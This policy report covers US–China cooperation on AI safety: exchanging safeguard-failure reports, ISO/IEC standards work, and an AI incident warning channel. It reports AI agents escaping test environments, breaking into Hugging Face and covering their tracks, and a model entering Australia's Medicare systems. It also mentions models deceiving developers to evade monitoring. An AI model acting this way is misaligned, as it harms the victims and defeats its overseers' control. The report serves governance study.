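The workshop should go ahead only if the written exchange has given each side at least one idea it wants to test and neither government objects. The hardest decision is whether to invite the accused companies. Leaving them all out would exclude DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose safeguards matter most because so many people use their models. The organizers could limit the first workshop to AIIA's own staff and companies that nobody has accused, then invite the others if it goes well. They should suspend the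 process if a participant uses the discussion in advertising or a legal complaint, or if new evidence shows a participating company running a distillation campaign during the talks.

As the last step, the two industry bodies would regularly exchange reports of safeguard failures, separately from the incident channel between the governments. A developer would file a report only after repairing the failure, and would leave out the prompts, the users' identities and any unrepaired software flaw.

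A useful report needs to contain very little, as this invented example shows. A filter missed requests for dangerous biological information when users spread them over several conversations, and testers got harmful answers in 12 of 200 attempts. After the developer began checking related conversations together, the same testers succeeded in 1 of 200. From this, another developer could test its own filter for the same weakness within days, without seeing any harmful prompts.

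Before reporting begins, the FMF should promise in writing not to use the reports to build profiles of Chinese companies, and AIIA should promise not to treat them as regulatory filings. Officials might still read the reports, so Chinese companies should file only what they would be willing to show a regulator, and American companies only what they would be willing to show Beijing. Each side could aim for two reports every six months.

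The reports should stop if attackers begin using a reported weakness before other developers have had time to fix it, or if one side sends nothing for two rounds. A less obvious warning sign would be reports that arrive on time but are too vague for another developer to test.

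## Writing a common standard

Reports of safeguard failures are comparable only if both sides count an "attempt" in the same way. An international standard could settle such points for every developer at once. The United States and China already write AI standards together, without needing a bilateral deal, in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Like dozens of other countries, each sends experts, submits comments and votes, then decides for itself whether to adopt the resulting standard.

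ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems, including who is responsible for them and how it assesses their risks. China adopted it as a national standard, GB/T 45081-2024, and Anthropic obtained certification under it in January 2025. An auditor can therefore check an American company and a Chinese one against the same requirements, although the two governments never negotiated over them. The requirements are general, and none is specific to weapons or loss of control.

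The work has continued through bad periods in US–China relations. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, as the trade war was beginning, and JTC 1 scheduled its November 2025 plenary for Chengdu. American participants can also use the export-control exemption for standards work.

### Who represents each country

*SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) reports that the committee had 49 voting members and 26 observers by September 2025. It had published 40 standards and was working on 61 more. Americans hold the two central posts, with Wael William Diab as chair and Heather Benko of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as committee manager. Ning Sun of China leads the working group on computational methods. The working group on trustworthiness, which handles most risk topics, has an Irish leader.

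Only countries vote. ANSI, a private non-profit, holds the American seat, and the Standardization Administration of China holds the Chinese one. The AI committee of INCITS, a standards developer that ANSI accredits, develops the American position. NIST staff take part on that committee alongside companies and researchers, but NIST does not cast the vote.

TC260 is also only indirectly connected to SC 42. China's counterpart committee for SC 42 is part of another national committee, TC28, while TC260 deals with SC 27, JTC 1's security subcommittee. The same electronics standards institute runs the secretariats of TC28 and TC260, so ideas can pass between them easily. TC260 can also contribute through SC 27, which is writing guidance on security threats to AI systems and works closely with SC 42. Any effort to have NIST and TC260 prepare a joint contribution should therefore involve INCITS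 and TC28 from the start.

### From proposal to publication

A full international standard normally goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member suggests a scope and gives reasons, often with a draft | Two thirds of the votes, and at least five members that promise experts | About 12 weeks |
| Working draft | Experts write the text in a working group | Consensus in the group | Several months to more than a year |
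| Committee draft | Countries comment, and the group answers each comment | Consensus in the committee | 8 to 16 weeks a round, sometimes several rounds |
| Enquiry draft | All ISO and IEC members may vote and comment | Two thirds of the committee's voting members in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Three months |
| Final draft | Members vote yes or no; the committee can skip this if the last draft needed no technical changes | The same majorities | 8 weeks |
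| Publication | ISO and IEC edit and issue the text | Each country decides whether to adopt it | A few weeks |

Committees plan for a standard to take 18, 24 or 36 months in total. ISO and IEC were due to introduce a single rulebook on October 5, 2026, according to *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026). The new rulebook replaces several overlapping ones, including JTC 1's own supplement, so anyone preparing a proposal should check the details against it.

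Neither country has a veto. Under ISO's rules for the enquiry vote, if all 49 voting members and nobody else voted, 33 would have to approve a text and 13 could block it. The United States or China would therefore need 12 allies to stop a draft and 32 to pass one. In practice, SC 42 is seldom that divided. In the minutes of its October 2024 meeting, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), resolutions are unanimous unless otherwise noted.

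### SC 42's nearest project

TS 25568, guidance on addressing risks in generative AI, is the closest thing SC 42 has to a frontier AI standard. The committee's American-run secretariat circulated the proposal in October 2024, and the proposed project leader, Qing An, had an Alibaba address. US agencies have since accused Alibaba of copying American models, but the project has gone ahead.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) lists the risks it covers. One is that malicious users could learn about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or create malware, without specialized training. Most of the others are more ordinary, such as false answers, leaks of personal information and copyright violations. Loss of control is not on the list. The project is meant to identify who is responsible for each risk at each stage of a system's life, which existing ISO standards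 do not do. Its scope doesn't mention capability thresholds.

The timetable for TS 25568 called for the text to reach at least the committee-draft stage by August 2025 and for publication in January 2027. SC 42 only began consulting on the committee draft on May 8, 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Because TS 25568 will be a technical specification, which can skip the enquiry vote, it may not be delayed much further. It could still give a later frontier standard an agreed division of responsibilities to build on.

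Singapore has proposed another relevant standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI, with a focus on benchmarks and adversarial testing. w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports that SC 42 was to discuss the proposal at its April meeting in Singapore. If CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory ever ran a joint test, this project would be a natural place to send what they learned about testing methods.

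### The American project on frontier AI

INCITS has a project much closer to the subject, INCITS 594202x, a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. ANSI announced it on June 16 in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The "202x" appears to be a placeholder for the publication year. The framework is meant to cover all of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems. The announcement gives advanced cyber and biological threats as examples of the dangers. It doesn't mention loss of control by name, although Rohit Israni, chair of the INCITS committee, referred to "increasingly autonomous" systems.

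Chris Meserole of the FMF endorsed the project in the announcement and moderated a panel on it in Denver in July, with panelists from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. The agenda, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as drawing on the risk-management processes that leading developers have published. ANSI's *Registration Is Open* (2026) specifies that INCITS has approved a project, though the agenda calls the framework itself "newly approved". ANSI's announcements from May to July mention no draft, and the one in June still invited people to help write the framework.

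There is no public record of anyone proposing the framework to SC 42. Proposing it would be fairly easy, because the INCITS committee writing it also prepares American proposals to SC 42. The committee could send an outline early and write the text with experts from other countries. Or it could finish an American standard first and have ANSI submit it under JTC 1's fast-track procedure, in which members vote on an existing text without drafting it together. The fast track saves time, but Chinese experts could do little except object to the finished text.

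China has no equivalent project. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework covers similar topics but is not a national standard, and TC260's framework is guidance. If the Standardization Administration approved a project to write a Chinese frontier standard while INCITS was still drafting, the two committees could exchange outlines before either text became hard to change.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST began a pilot in 2025 to speed up the early stages of writing standards. It publishes an outline, collects public comments, and writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft". It then gives the draft to a standards body, which can change or ignore it. The first topics included testing and the documentation of AI models and datasets.

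The Frontier Model Forum (2025) commented on the testing outline that September, arguing mainly that testers can't specify in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The inputs, outputs and likely errors are well understood for a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, but they are open-ended for a frontier model, so its testers need to work out who might misuse it and how before they choose the tests. The Forum therefore asked for an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It also recommended that NIST contribute the draft to SC 42, and it wanted the guidance to extend existing ISO/IEC standards rather than replace them.

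Some of the FMF's other requests would need negotiation with China. The FMF wants testers to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other tools already allow, but OpenAI and the Chinese open-weight framework use different baselines for it. A common standard could require developers to state their baseline without prescribing one. The FMF also wants tests of a bare model kept separate from tests of a complete system with its filters. That separation would have prevented some of the confusion over CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models.

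A zero draft is convenient for a US–China exchange because it is public, nobody has voted on it, and a Chinese institute can comment on it directly. But NIST chooses the topic and writes the first version, and Chinese experts may prefer a text they helped to write from the start.

### What to standardize first

Terms seem a good place to start, since Chinese and American documents use "loss of control" in several senses, though even definitions take time. ISO and IEC published their AI vocabulary in 2022, before generative AI became widespread, and are now amending it to add the missing terms. The enquiry vote on the amendment closed in November 2025, and the European entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) lists a publication date of March 2027.

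Thresholds would be more useful, but the two sides have less to work with. The American government's cyber threshold is classified, and NIST and TC260 have no comparable public figure. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers at the Denver conference considered how thresholds and threat modeling could substitute for data that does not yet exist. That supports including thresholds in a standard, but not any particular number. A first edition could require all developers to set a threshold for each severe risk and explain how they chose it.

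The next choice is between process and performance requirements. A process requirement might have a developer test for cyber capability before release and record who accepted the remaining risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes such standards as requiring organizations to establish roles, risk processes and continuous improvement. A performance requirement might be that trained testers fail to get past the safeguards in at least 98 percent of attempts. The 90 percent pass mark in China's generative AI standard is a performance requirement.

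Process requirements are easier to agree on, but it is also easier for a developer to meet them without becoming safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no current law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A company could follow a process standard perfectly and still set a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

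The best first version of the standard would probably combine process requirements with a common form for reporting results. The form would record the exact model, the tools and number of attempts that testers had, whether safeguards were on, the baseline, the developer's own threshold and the score with its margin of error. Regulators and customers in either country could then spot a lax threshold by comparing it with others, though the standard would not force anyone to be safe. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a comparison by researchers from Oxford and other institutions, also suggests that company frameworks and international risk-management standards could reinforce each other.

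### ISO/IEC or the UN agency

The main alternative to SC 42 is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, whose members are governments. Chinese participants might prefer it because China has said it prefers the UN as the main forum. CAICT is already active there. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAICT launched an initiative at an ITU summit in July 2026 for organizations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. An ITU study group is also working on benchmarking.

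SC 42 is a better place than the ITU to develop a risk-management standard, although the ITU can be quicker than ISO once a text is mature. The US government prefers industry-led standards, and the American frontier developers' own forum has recommended SC 42. Without those companies, the standard would fail to serve most of its purpose. The ITU could still contribute benchmarks, because its standards arm already has a liaison with JTC 1.

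### Years against months

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 within two months of each other, but SC 42 works much more slowly. Its meeting record in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), compared with publication dates, shows that its requirements for AI auditors took about two years and nine months to get from the decision to hold a vote on the proposal to publication. Its guidance on bias took three years, its guidance on impact assessment slightly longer, and its text on explaining AI decisions almost five years, from October 2020 to September 2025. Extensions are common. *Opening Plenary Report, Versailles, October 2024* (Filip, 2024) records that the trustworthiness group extended one project's schedule from 24 months to 36 and another's from 18 to 36.

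Defenders of the process reply that a standard does not have to change with every new model. The Denver speakers discussed writing standards general enough to last. A rule that testers must report how many attempts they made will be as useful in 2030 as it is now. Details that change faster can go into a technical specification or an annex, and a zero draft or the INCITS text would give SC 42 a text to start from. Companies can also use a draft before it is final.

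This answers the objection for terms, procedures and report forms, but not for numerical thresholds or named tests, which could be obsolete before the vote. Requirements can also be too abstract. One to "test appropriately" would never become obsolete, but it would not settle what testing is needed. The two countries should use SC 42 for matters that testers have already found they agree on, and respond to new dangers elsewhere.

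### Standards as a national advantage

The second objection is that each government uses standards to help its own companies. Both do so fairly visibly. CAISI's mandate includes American dominance of international standards. At a summit in India in February 2026, White House and Commerce officials appeared with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI to discuss standards for AI agents, including Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to other software, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026). China is building its own institutions. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed the agreement establishing its World AI Cooperation Organization, and that participants in a Brookings discussion thought the United States and China might split over agent standards.

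JTC 1 has already had a similar dispute, over a Chinese wireless security standard called WAPI. In 2003 China announced that all wireless equipment sold there must use WAPI, but foreign makers could get its encryption only through selected Chinese companies. China suspended the rule in 2004 after American protests, then submitted WAPI to JTC 1 for fast-track approval. In 2006 the members rejected WAPI and approved a rival American-backed standard, and Chinese officials complained that the process had been unfair.

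Companies have less to fight over in a risk-management standard than in a wireless one. WAPI determined whose equipment would work in the Chinese market, whereas a report form for safety tests involves few patents and doesn't stop anyone's model from running. The voting rules also help, because the other 47 members have little reason to favor either country. TS 25568 shows that an Alibaba employee and an American secretariat can work on the same text.

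The objection still partly applies to the INCITS framework. The framework draws on the published practices of leading developers, and its most prominent backer represents American companies that mostly sell access to closed models. If the framework required developers to monitor users after release, Chinese open-weight developers could not comply, and Chinese delegates would reasonably suspect a motive other than safety.

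The INCITS committee could reduce that suspicion by adding a part on open-weight models that draws partly on work by Concordia AI and Z.ai, and by proposing a Chinese co-editor when it takes the project to SC 42. It would have to do this while the text is still an outline. WAPI reached JTC 1 as a finished national standard, and China could receive a finished American framework in much the same way.

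## Warning the other government of an AI incident

A government that finds AI agents breaking into its hospitals needs to know within hours whether another state is attacking it. SC 42 is too slow for this because it takes years to finish a text. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could help, but neither government has announced that the channel is working or published much about it beyond its name.

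### What is public about the channel

The idea of an AI incident alert system came from the American side. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed it to Chinese officials in New York and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Within a week, both governments had published an agreement to establish a channel. But a week after that, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Most likely, the leaders agreed to have a channel and left the procedure for later. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), also described the channel as still a concept.

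Bessent has said in general terms that the channel should let either government quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed risks including AI agents that nobody controls, and criminals or terrorists using AI for cyber or biological attacks. In a CNBC interview reported in 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent called the channel an emergency line and said he wanted protocols that would give both sides a common view of the main risks.

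As of early December, the two governments have agreed on the channel but not built it. On November 17, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after a warning. The governments also have not published a message format or a deadline, or said whether the recipient must answer. The design choices below are proposals.

After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Washington would therefore probably refuse a joint body with power to investigate incidents, but would find it easier to accept a promise by each government to call the other.

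### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are separate tools, and that a system built for one tends to work badly for the others. People often use the three terms interchangeably. The last row of the table applies the FMF's distinction to the United States and China.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
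|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, mostly before any harm | After a defined event, within a deadline | Immediate, while the event continues |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Main actors | Developers, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and those affected |
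| Possible US–China form | Expert meetings and exchanges between industry bodies | None: each government collects its own reports | A technical contact opened for one incident |

The incident channel does not fit neatly into any column. A particular event triggers it, as with reporting, but the notice passes between equals. Neither government has authority over the other or can fine it for a late report.

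If the warning line also carried routine sharing, the officer on duty would receive many reports of jailbreaks and near misses and might overlook an urgent message. If companies had to report through it, they would be admitting their failures to a foreign government, and their lawyers would keep every message as short as possible. Responding to an incident requires people who can read server logs and shut down agents, and those people work for the developer and the victim. The FMF warns that a duty to report does not enable the recipient to act.

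The Frontier Model Forum is unlikely to relay companies' incident reports to governments. In slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop, it described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Each government therefore needs its own way to learn about incidents from companies before it can warn the other.

### How earlier lines worked

The two countries have set up several direct lines since the 1990s. Most failures had little to do with the equipment.

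A telephone line between the two presidents opened in 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States called the bombing a mistake caused by bad maps. President Bill Clinton tried to reach President Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not take a call until a week after the bombing. The leadership in Beijing apparently wanted to settle its position before talking, so better equipment would not have shortened the delay.

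The two militaries had no hotline of their own in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to get an answer from Chinese officials, and China held the American crew for 11 days. The defense ministries opened a telephone link in 2008 to clear up such incidents. Ministers have used it for some scheduled calls, but it has a poor record in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request for a call.

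Military contact has sometimes worked better. General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021. Milley later told Congress that intelligence showed the Chinese were worried about an American attack, and that he had assured them none was coming. The two officers had a working relationship, and Milley was offering reassurance, which is easier to accept than an accusation.

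The closest precedent in subject is the cybercrime hotline that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2015, along with regular talks between ministers. It had a narrow purpose, which was to let officials escalate stalled requests for help with cybercrime investigations. The hotline opened in 2016, but the public summaries of the talks do not name a case that it resolved. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the talks with a new dialogue, which met once.

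The US military warns foreign satellite operators, including China, when it expects a dangerous approach in orbit. In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to dodge satellites belonging to the American company SpaceX. The United States replied that China had not contacted it and that, by its own calculations, neither approach had been risky enough for an emergency warning. The two sides had a contact point but had not agreed on what was dangerous. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche sees the same gap in AI and argues that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

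### What counts as an incident

Huxiu reports that CLTR, a British research institute, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by August 2026, including 306 in July. Probably few of these were emergencies for a foreign government, so someone has to select the ones worth a warning.

Small errors in that selection would fill the channel with false alarms. Suppose officials see 300 possible incidents a month and three deserve a warning. If they recognize all three but also forward 5 percent of the other 297, they send about 18 warnings, 15 of them false alarms. At an error rate of 1 percent, they would send about six, half of them false. A narrow definition of which incidents deserve a warning is therefore worth having, even if it misses some borderline cases.

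A government should send a warning if an AI incident could seriously harm people or essential services in the other country, or if the other government could mistake it for a deliberate attack. These two criteria would cover most of what the channel is for. The second can justify a warning about an incident that has done little damage, such as an escaped agent that is only scanning the network of a power company in the other country.

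The two governments may still want different things on the list. Brown notes that China's spy chief warned in September of AI-driven "cognitive" warfare that could threaten political stability. Chinese officials might therefore want warnings about large amounts of AI-written political content, which American officials would see as a request to police speech. Leaving political content out of the channel, as in the other exchanges, would avoid that dispute.

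Bessent described another difficult case to Axios, in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. A channel limited to warnings about each country's own models would not cover this case, because the model was Chinese and an American company held the evidence. The rules should also let either government warn the other when it discovers harm to that country.

### Who decides

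According to Huxiu's commentary, the main unsettled question is who judges whether something is a "serious" threat to national security. It adds that China insists on reciprocity and does not want one side to set the definition alone. Negotiating a full definition could take as long as writing a standard. A quicker solution would be to let the sender decide when to warn and let the recipient ask for clarification at any time, with a short list of agreed examples to guide both.

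Each government also has to decide internally whether to send a warning. In the US, Bessent leads the talks, but the people who could judge an AI incident work mainly at CAISI, the National Security Agency and the civilian cyber defense agency. If all of them had to approve a warning, it would arrive too late. One official should be authorized to send a first notice after consulting whoever is available, and ministers should decide only on the later, more detailed messages.

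A government can warn only about incidents it knows of. No federal statute specifically requires an American AI developer to tell the federal government that its agents have escaped, and federal reviews of models are voluntary. Under the state laws described below, reports go to state offices. California's office may pass them to the federal government but is not required to.

### How soon to warn

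The two countries measure urgency differently in their domestic reporting rules. The 72-hour limit in the New York row comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier AI developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
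| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier AI developers | The state | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Operators of critical infrastructure | The regulator for their sector and the police | 1 hour |
| The same Chinese rules | Most other network operators | The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | 4 hours |

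China's deadlines are much shorter, but its rules cover harm to networks, so the operator of the damaged network must report, whether or not AI was involved. The rules apply to incidents China grades as "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information. A Chinese developer whose agents broke into a foreign company might have no clear duty to report, since its own network would be unharmed. The American state laws put the duty on the developer, which is more useful for the incident channel, but their deadlines are too long for a warning.

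California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count too, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company might not qualify if nobody was injured.

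The FMF warns that some short reporting deadlines produce unreliable reports because they are set as if the reporter had already found the root cause. China's rules sensibly allow an operator that cannot yet establish the cause to report its identity and the basic facts first, then add the rest later. It must send a full account within 30 days of finishing responding to the incident.

The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which both countries have joined, works in a similar way. Governments wrote it after the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. A country must immediately notify any state that its accident could affect, then supply details as they become available.

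The two governments could agree to send a first notice through the incident channel within four hours of having good reason to believe that an incident qualifies, an update within 24 hours, and a fuller account within 72. When the deadline starts matters more than the exact number of hours, because a government could put off notice for weeks if the deadline started only once investigators were certain.

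### What to say, who receives it and what happens next

A first notice should separate what the sender knows, what it suspects and what it does not know. It should say whether the incident is still going on and what the recipient can do to protect itself. It should leave out guesses about the cause, because the recipient may plan its response around a guess and then suspect the sender of lying when the sender corrects it.

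Warnings should go to a desk staffed at all hours rather than to a minister's telephone, because for most of the year 6 p.m. on Friday in Washington is 6 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. The State Department already runs a suitable desk, the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has exchanged formatted notices with Moscow since 1988. In China, the national cyber emergency center, CNCERT/CC, has technical staff and experience with foreign reports, but it would need a direct route to the Foreign Ministry and the CAC. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by Lim and Kok, also recommends designated contact points, along with a classification of incidents and emergency procedures.

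The first notice is better sent in writing than given in a call. Both desks could prepare a form in English and Chinese with most of the wording fixed in advance, so that nobody has to translate under pressure. A call between technical staff could follow.

The receiving government should only have to confirm within an hour that the message has arrived. A junior officer can do that without implying that Beijing or Washington accepts the sender's account. The recipient could then ask questions, offer its own logs or say nothing more. Once the incident is over, the two sides should discuss its lessons at the expert meetings.

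### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 on Hugging Face shows how such a warning might have worked. Lim and Kok describe an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, and a report they link to adds that the agents tried to cover their tracks. The known sequence is roughly this:

- In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, whose staff fought back with the help of an open Chinese model.
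- The same month, OpenAI disclosed that a system had gone rogue during testing, which appears to be the same episode, and Reuters reported that the White House was monitoring it.
- In September, Bessent said that responsibility lay with OpenAI's management, not with "a bunch of agents".

The channel did not exist in July, and neither government has said that Washington warned Beijing privately. Lim and Kok date the attack only to the month, so this example counts from hour 0, when OpenAI's staff first have good evidence that the intruders are their own agents. By hour 1, OpenAI would tell Hugging Face and the US government. By hour 4, the American desk could send something like this invented notice:

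> This is our first notice of a serious AI incident, which is still in progress. AI agents operated by a US company have entered the systems of Hugging Face without permission. The company did not intend this. We have checked with our military and intelligence agencies, and none of them ordered it. We do not know how the agents got out of their test environment, whether they changed any published model, or whether they have reached systems in China. The company is shutting the agents down and keeping its records. As a precaution, we suggest pausing automatic downloads from Hugging Face and checking your networks for the attached addresses. We will send our next message within 20 hours, or at once if we find effects in China.

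China had a practical interest in the incident even though the victim was a company based in the United States. Many Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face, and a tampered file could have spread to users in both countries. If Chinese security teams had seen the same addresses in their own logs, a warning would also have given them an explanation other than an attack by the US government.

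The notice would have revealed that an American developer had agents able to break into a real company, and that the developer had lost control of them for a time. Chinese analysts could have used this to draw conclusions about American capabilities. The attached addresses would have shown a little of the infrastructure the agents used, which the victim could already see. The notice leaves out the model's name, the number of agents, the software flaws they used and how they escaped, because none of these would help a Chinese defender in the first few hours. Since OpenAI made a public disclosure the same month, Washington would have given up days or weeks of secrecy at most.

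The sentence about military and intelligence agencies is the most important and the riskiest. If the desk could not complete that check in four hours, it should say the check was continuing. If it issued a denial that later turned out to be false, the other government would have no reason to trust any later notice.

In its update at hour 24, the United States could report whether the agents had changed any files, and at hour 72 it could explain which precautions had worked. Officials could rehearse the same case with the roles reversed, with agents from a Chinese company attacking an American site. American officials should include in their own notice anything they would want China to tell them in that case.

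### The Medicare breach

A quieter incident the month before, in June 2026, shows the limits of any deadline. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

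Australia is one of the closest American allies and shares intelligence with Washington every day, yet it waited more than two months to hear about the Medicare intrusion. China could hardly expect to hear sooner under the same arrangements. Nobody in the Australian government seems to have noticed the intrusion, so only OpenAI could have reported it. The attack on Hugging Face was much harder to miss, because the company's staff were fighting the intruders as it happened.

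A long delay can mean that the developer found the breach late, or that it found the breach early and told nobody. A reporting deadline helps only in the second case. In the first, developers need to monitor their agents closely enough during tests to notice when one leaves the test environment. An incident channel between governments cannot make up for either failure.

Judged by the two questions proposed earlier, a similar intrusion into a Chinese health agency would deserve a warning even if the model had opened only statistics. If Chinese investigators found an American model inside a government system three months later, they would have little reason to believe it got there by accident.

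### How the channel could fail

Given the record of earlier hotlines, the most likely failure is that the receiving government doesn't reply. Requiring each side to confirm receipt would help. So would a weekly test message, because both desks would then know the line worked and would treat a missing reply as unusual. If no reply came within an hour, the sender could repeat the notice through its embassy. A government might also delay sending a warning because it is embarrassed by an accident at one of its own companies. Manoj Harjani, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, supports the mechanism but questions whether the two sides will use it effectively.

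AI systems themselves could cause false alarms. Huxiu retells a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East in spring 2026. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst saw that the intelligence was baseless and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not familiar with the matter. CNN published its story two days before the New York talks, and Huxiu suggests that the near miss led to the incident channel. The timing alone does not show this, and the two leaders had already discussed an AI dialogue in May.

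The military line would have handled the ship, but the case also offers a lesson for the AI line. If an AI tool first flags an incident, a person should check the underlying evidence before anyone sends a warning. The form should also make it easy to withdraw a notice. Officials who expect a reprimand for a mistaken warning will wait until they are certain, which defeats the purpose of a four-hour deadline.

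Blame is harder to address by agreement. A notice about an escaped agent is close to a confession, and the recipient could quote it in a trade dispute or use it to justify sanctions on the company. The two governments could agree that sending a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility and that neither will publish one without the other's consent, but they could not stop the recipient from acting on what it learns. Some blame might even be useful, because a foreign government most needs to hear that an attack was not an act of state. When Bessent held OpenAI's managers responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, he was also attributing it to a company's failure rather than to the US government.

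Governments or criminals could also use the line to deceive. A government could attack the other's networks and then blame an "escaped agent" to delay retaliation. It could send a false warning to see how the other side's defenders react, or ask for logs that would help it plan a later intrusion. A criminal could use a cloned voice to imitate a duty officer, which is another reason to prefer digitally signed written messages.

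No wording can rule out a lie, so a notice should never require the recipient to lower its defenses. The recipient should block the traffic first and judge the explanation afterwards. Each notice should contain at least one fact that the recipient can check independently, such as the network addresses in the Hugging Face example or the time when the sender will shut the agents down. If the traffic continues after that time, the recipient knows that the sender is either lying or wrong about the incident.

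## Checking what is shared and judging whether trust has grown

A government that receives an incident notice can check whether the hostile traffic stops at the promised time. Most other claims the two countries might exchange are harder to check. In the invented safeguard report, testers got past a filter in 12 of 200 attempts before a repair and 1 of 200 afterwards. An American reading a Chinese developer's report, or the reverse, has to decide how far to believe the second figure. Technical trust is confidence based on checks and experience, not on goodwill, so it grows only when people check such claims and find them true.

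### From reading a claim to inspecting the hardware

The easiest check is to compare the claim with published work, to see whether similar filters have produced similar results elsewhere and whether the figures fit the company's earlier documents. Anyone can do this without permission, but it would not catch a careful liar.

Repeating the test is better, and a partial repeat may be enough. Suppose outside testers make 50 attempts and all of them fail. If the filter still let through 6 percent of attempts, as it did before the repair, all 50 would fail only about 4.5 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. One success among the 50 would be only weak evidence against the claimed rate of 1 in 200, because at that rate about 22 percent of such trials would have at least one success. The outside testers would have to be as skilled as the originals and have access to the company's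 own service, where the filter runs.

An auditor can examine records that outsiders never see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' claims using staff interviews, details of training and records of computing use. It grades audits on four levels, starting with level 1, the best current practice, which still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, involves deeper access and covers the whole company. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. An audit in 2026 can therefore catch mistakes and exaggeration, but may miss a determined attempt to deceive.

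Outsiders usually get only a summary of an audit, so they have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. Chinese officials are unlikely to trust an American firm that an American developer pays. A mixed team or an auditor from a third country would be more convincing to both governments.

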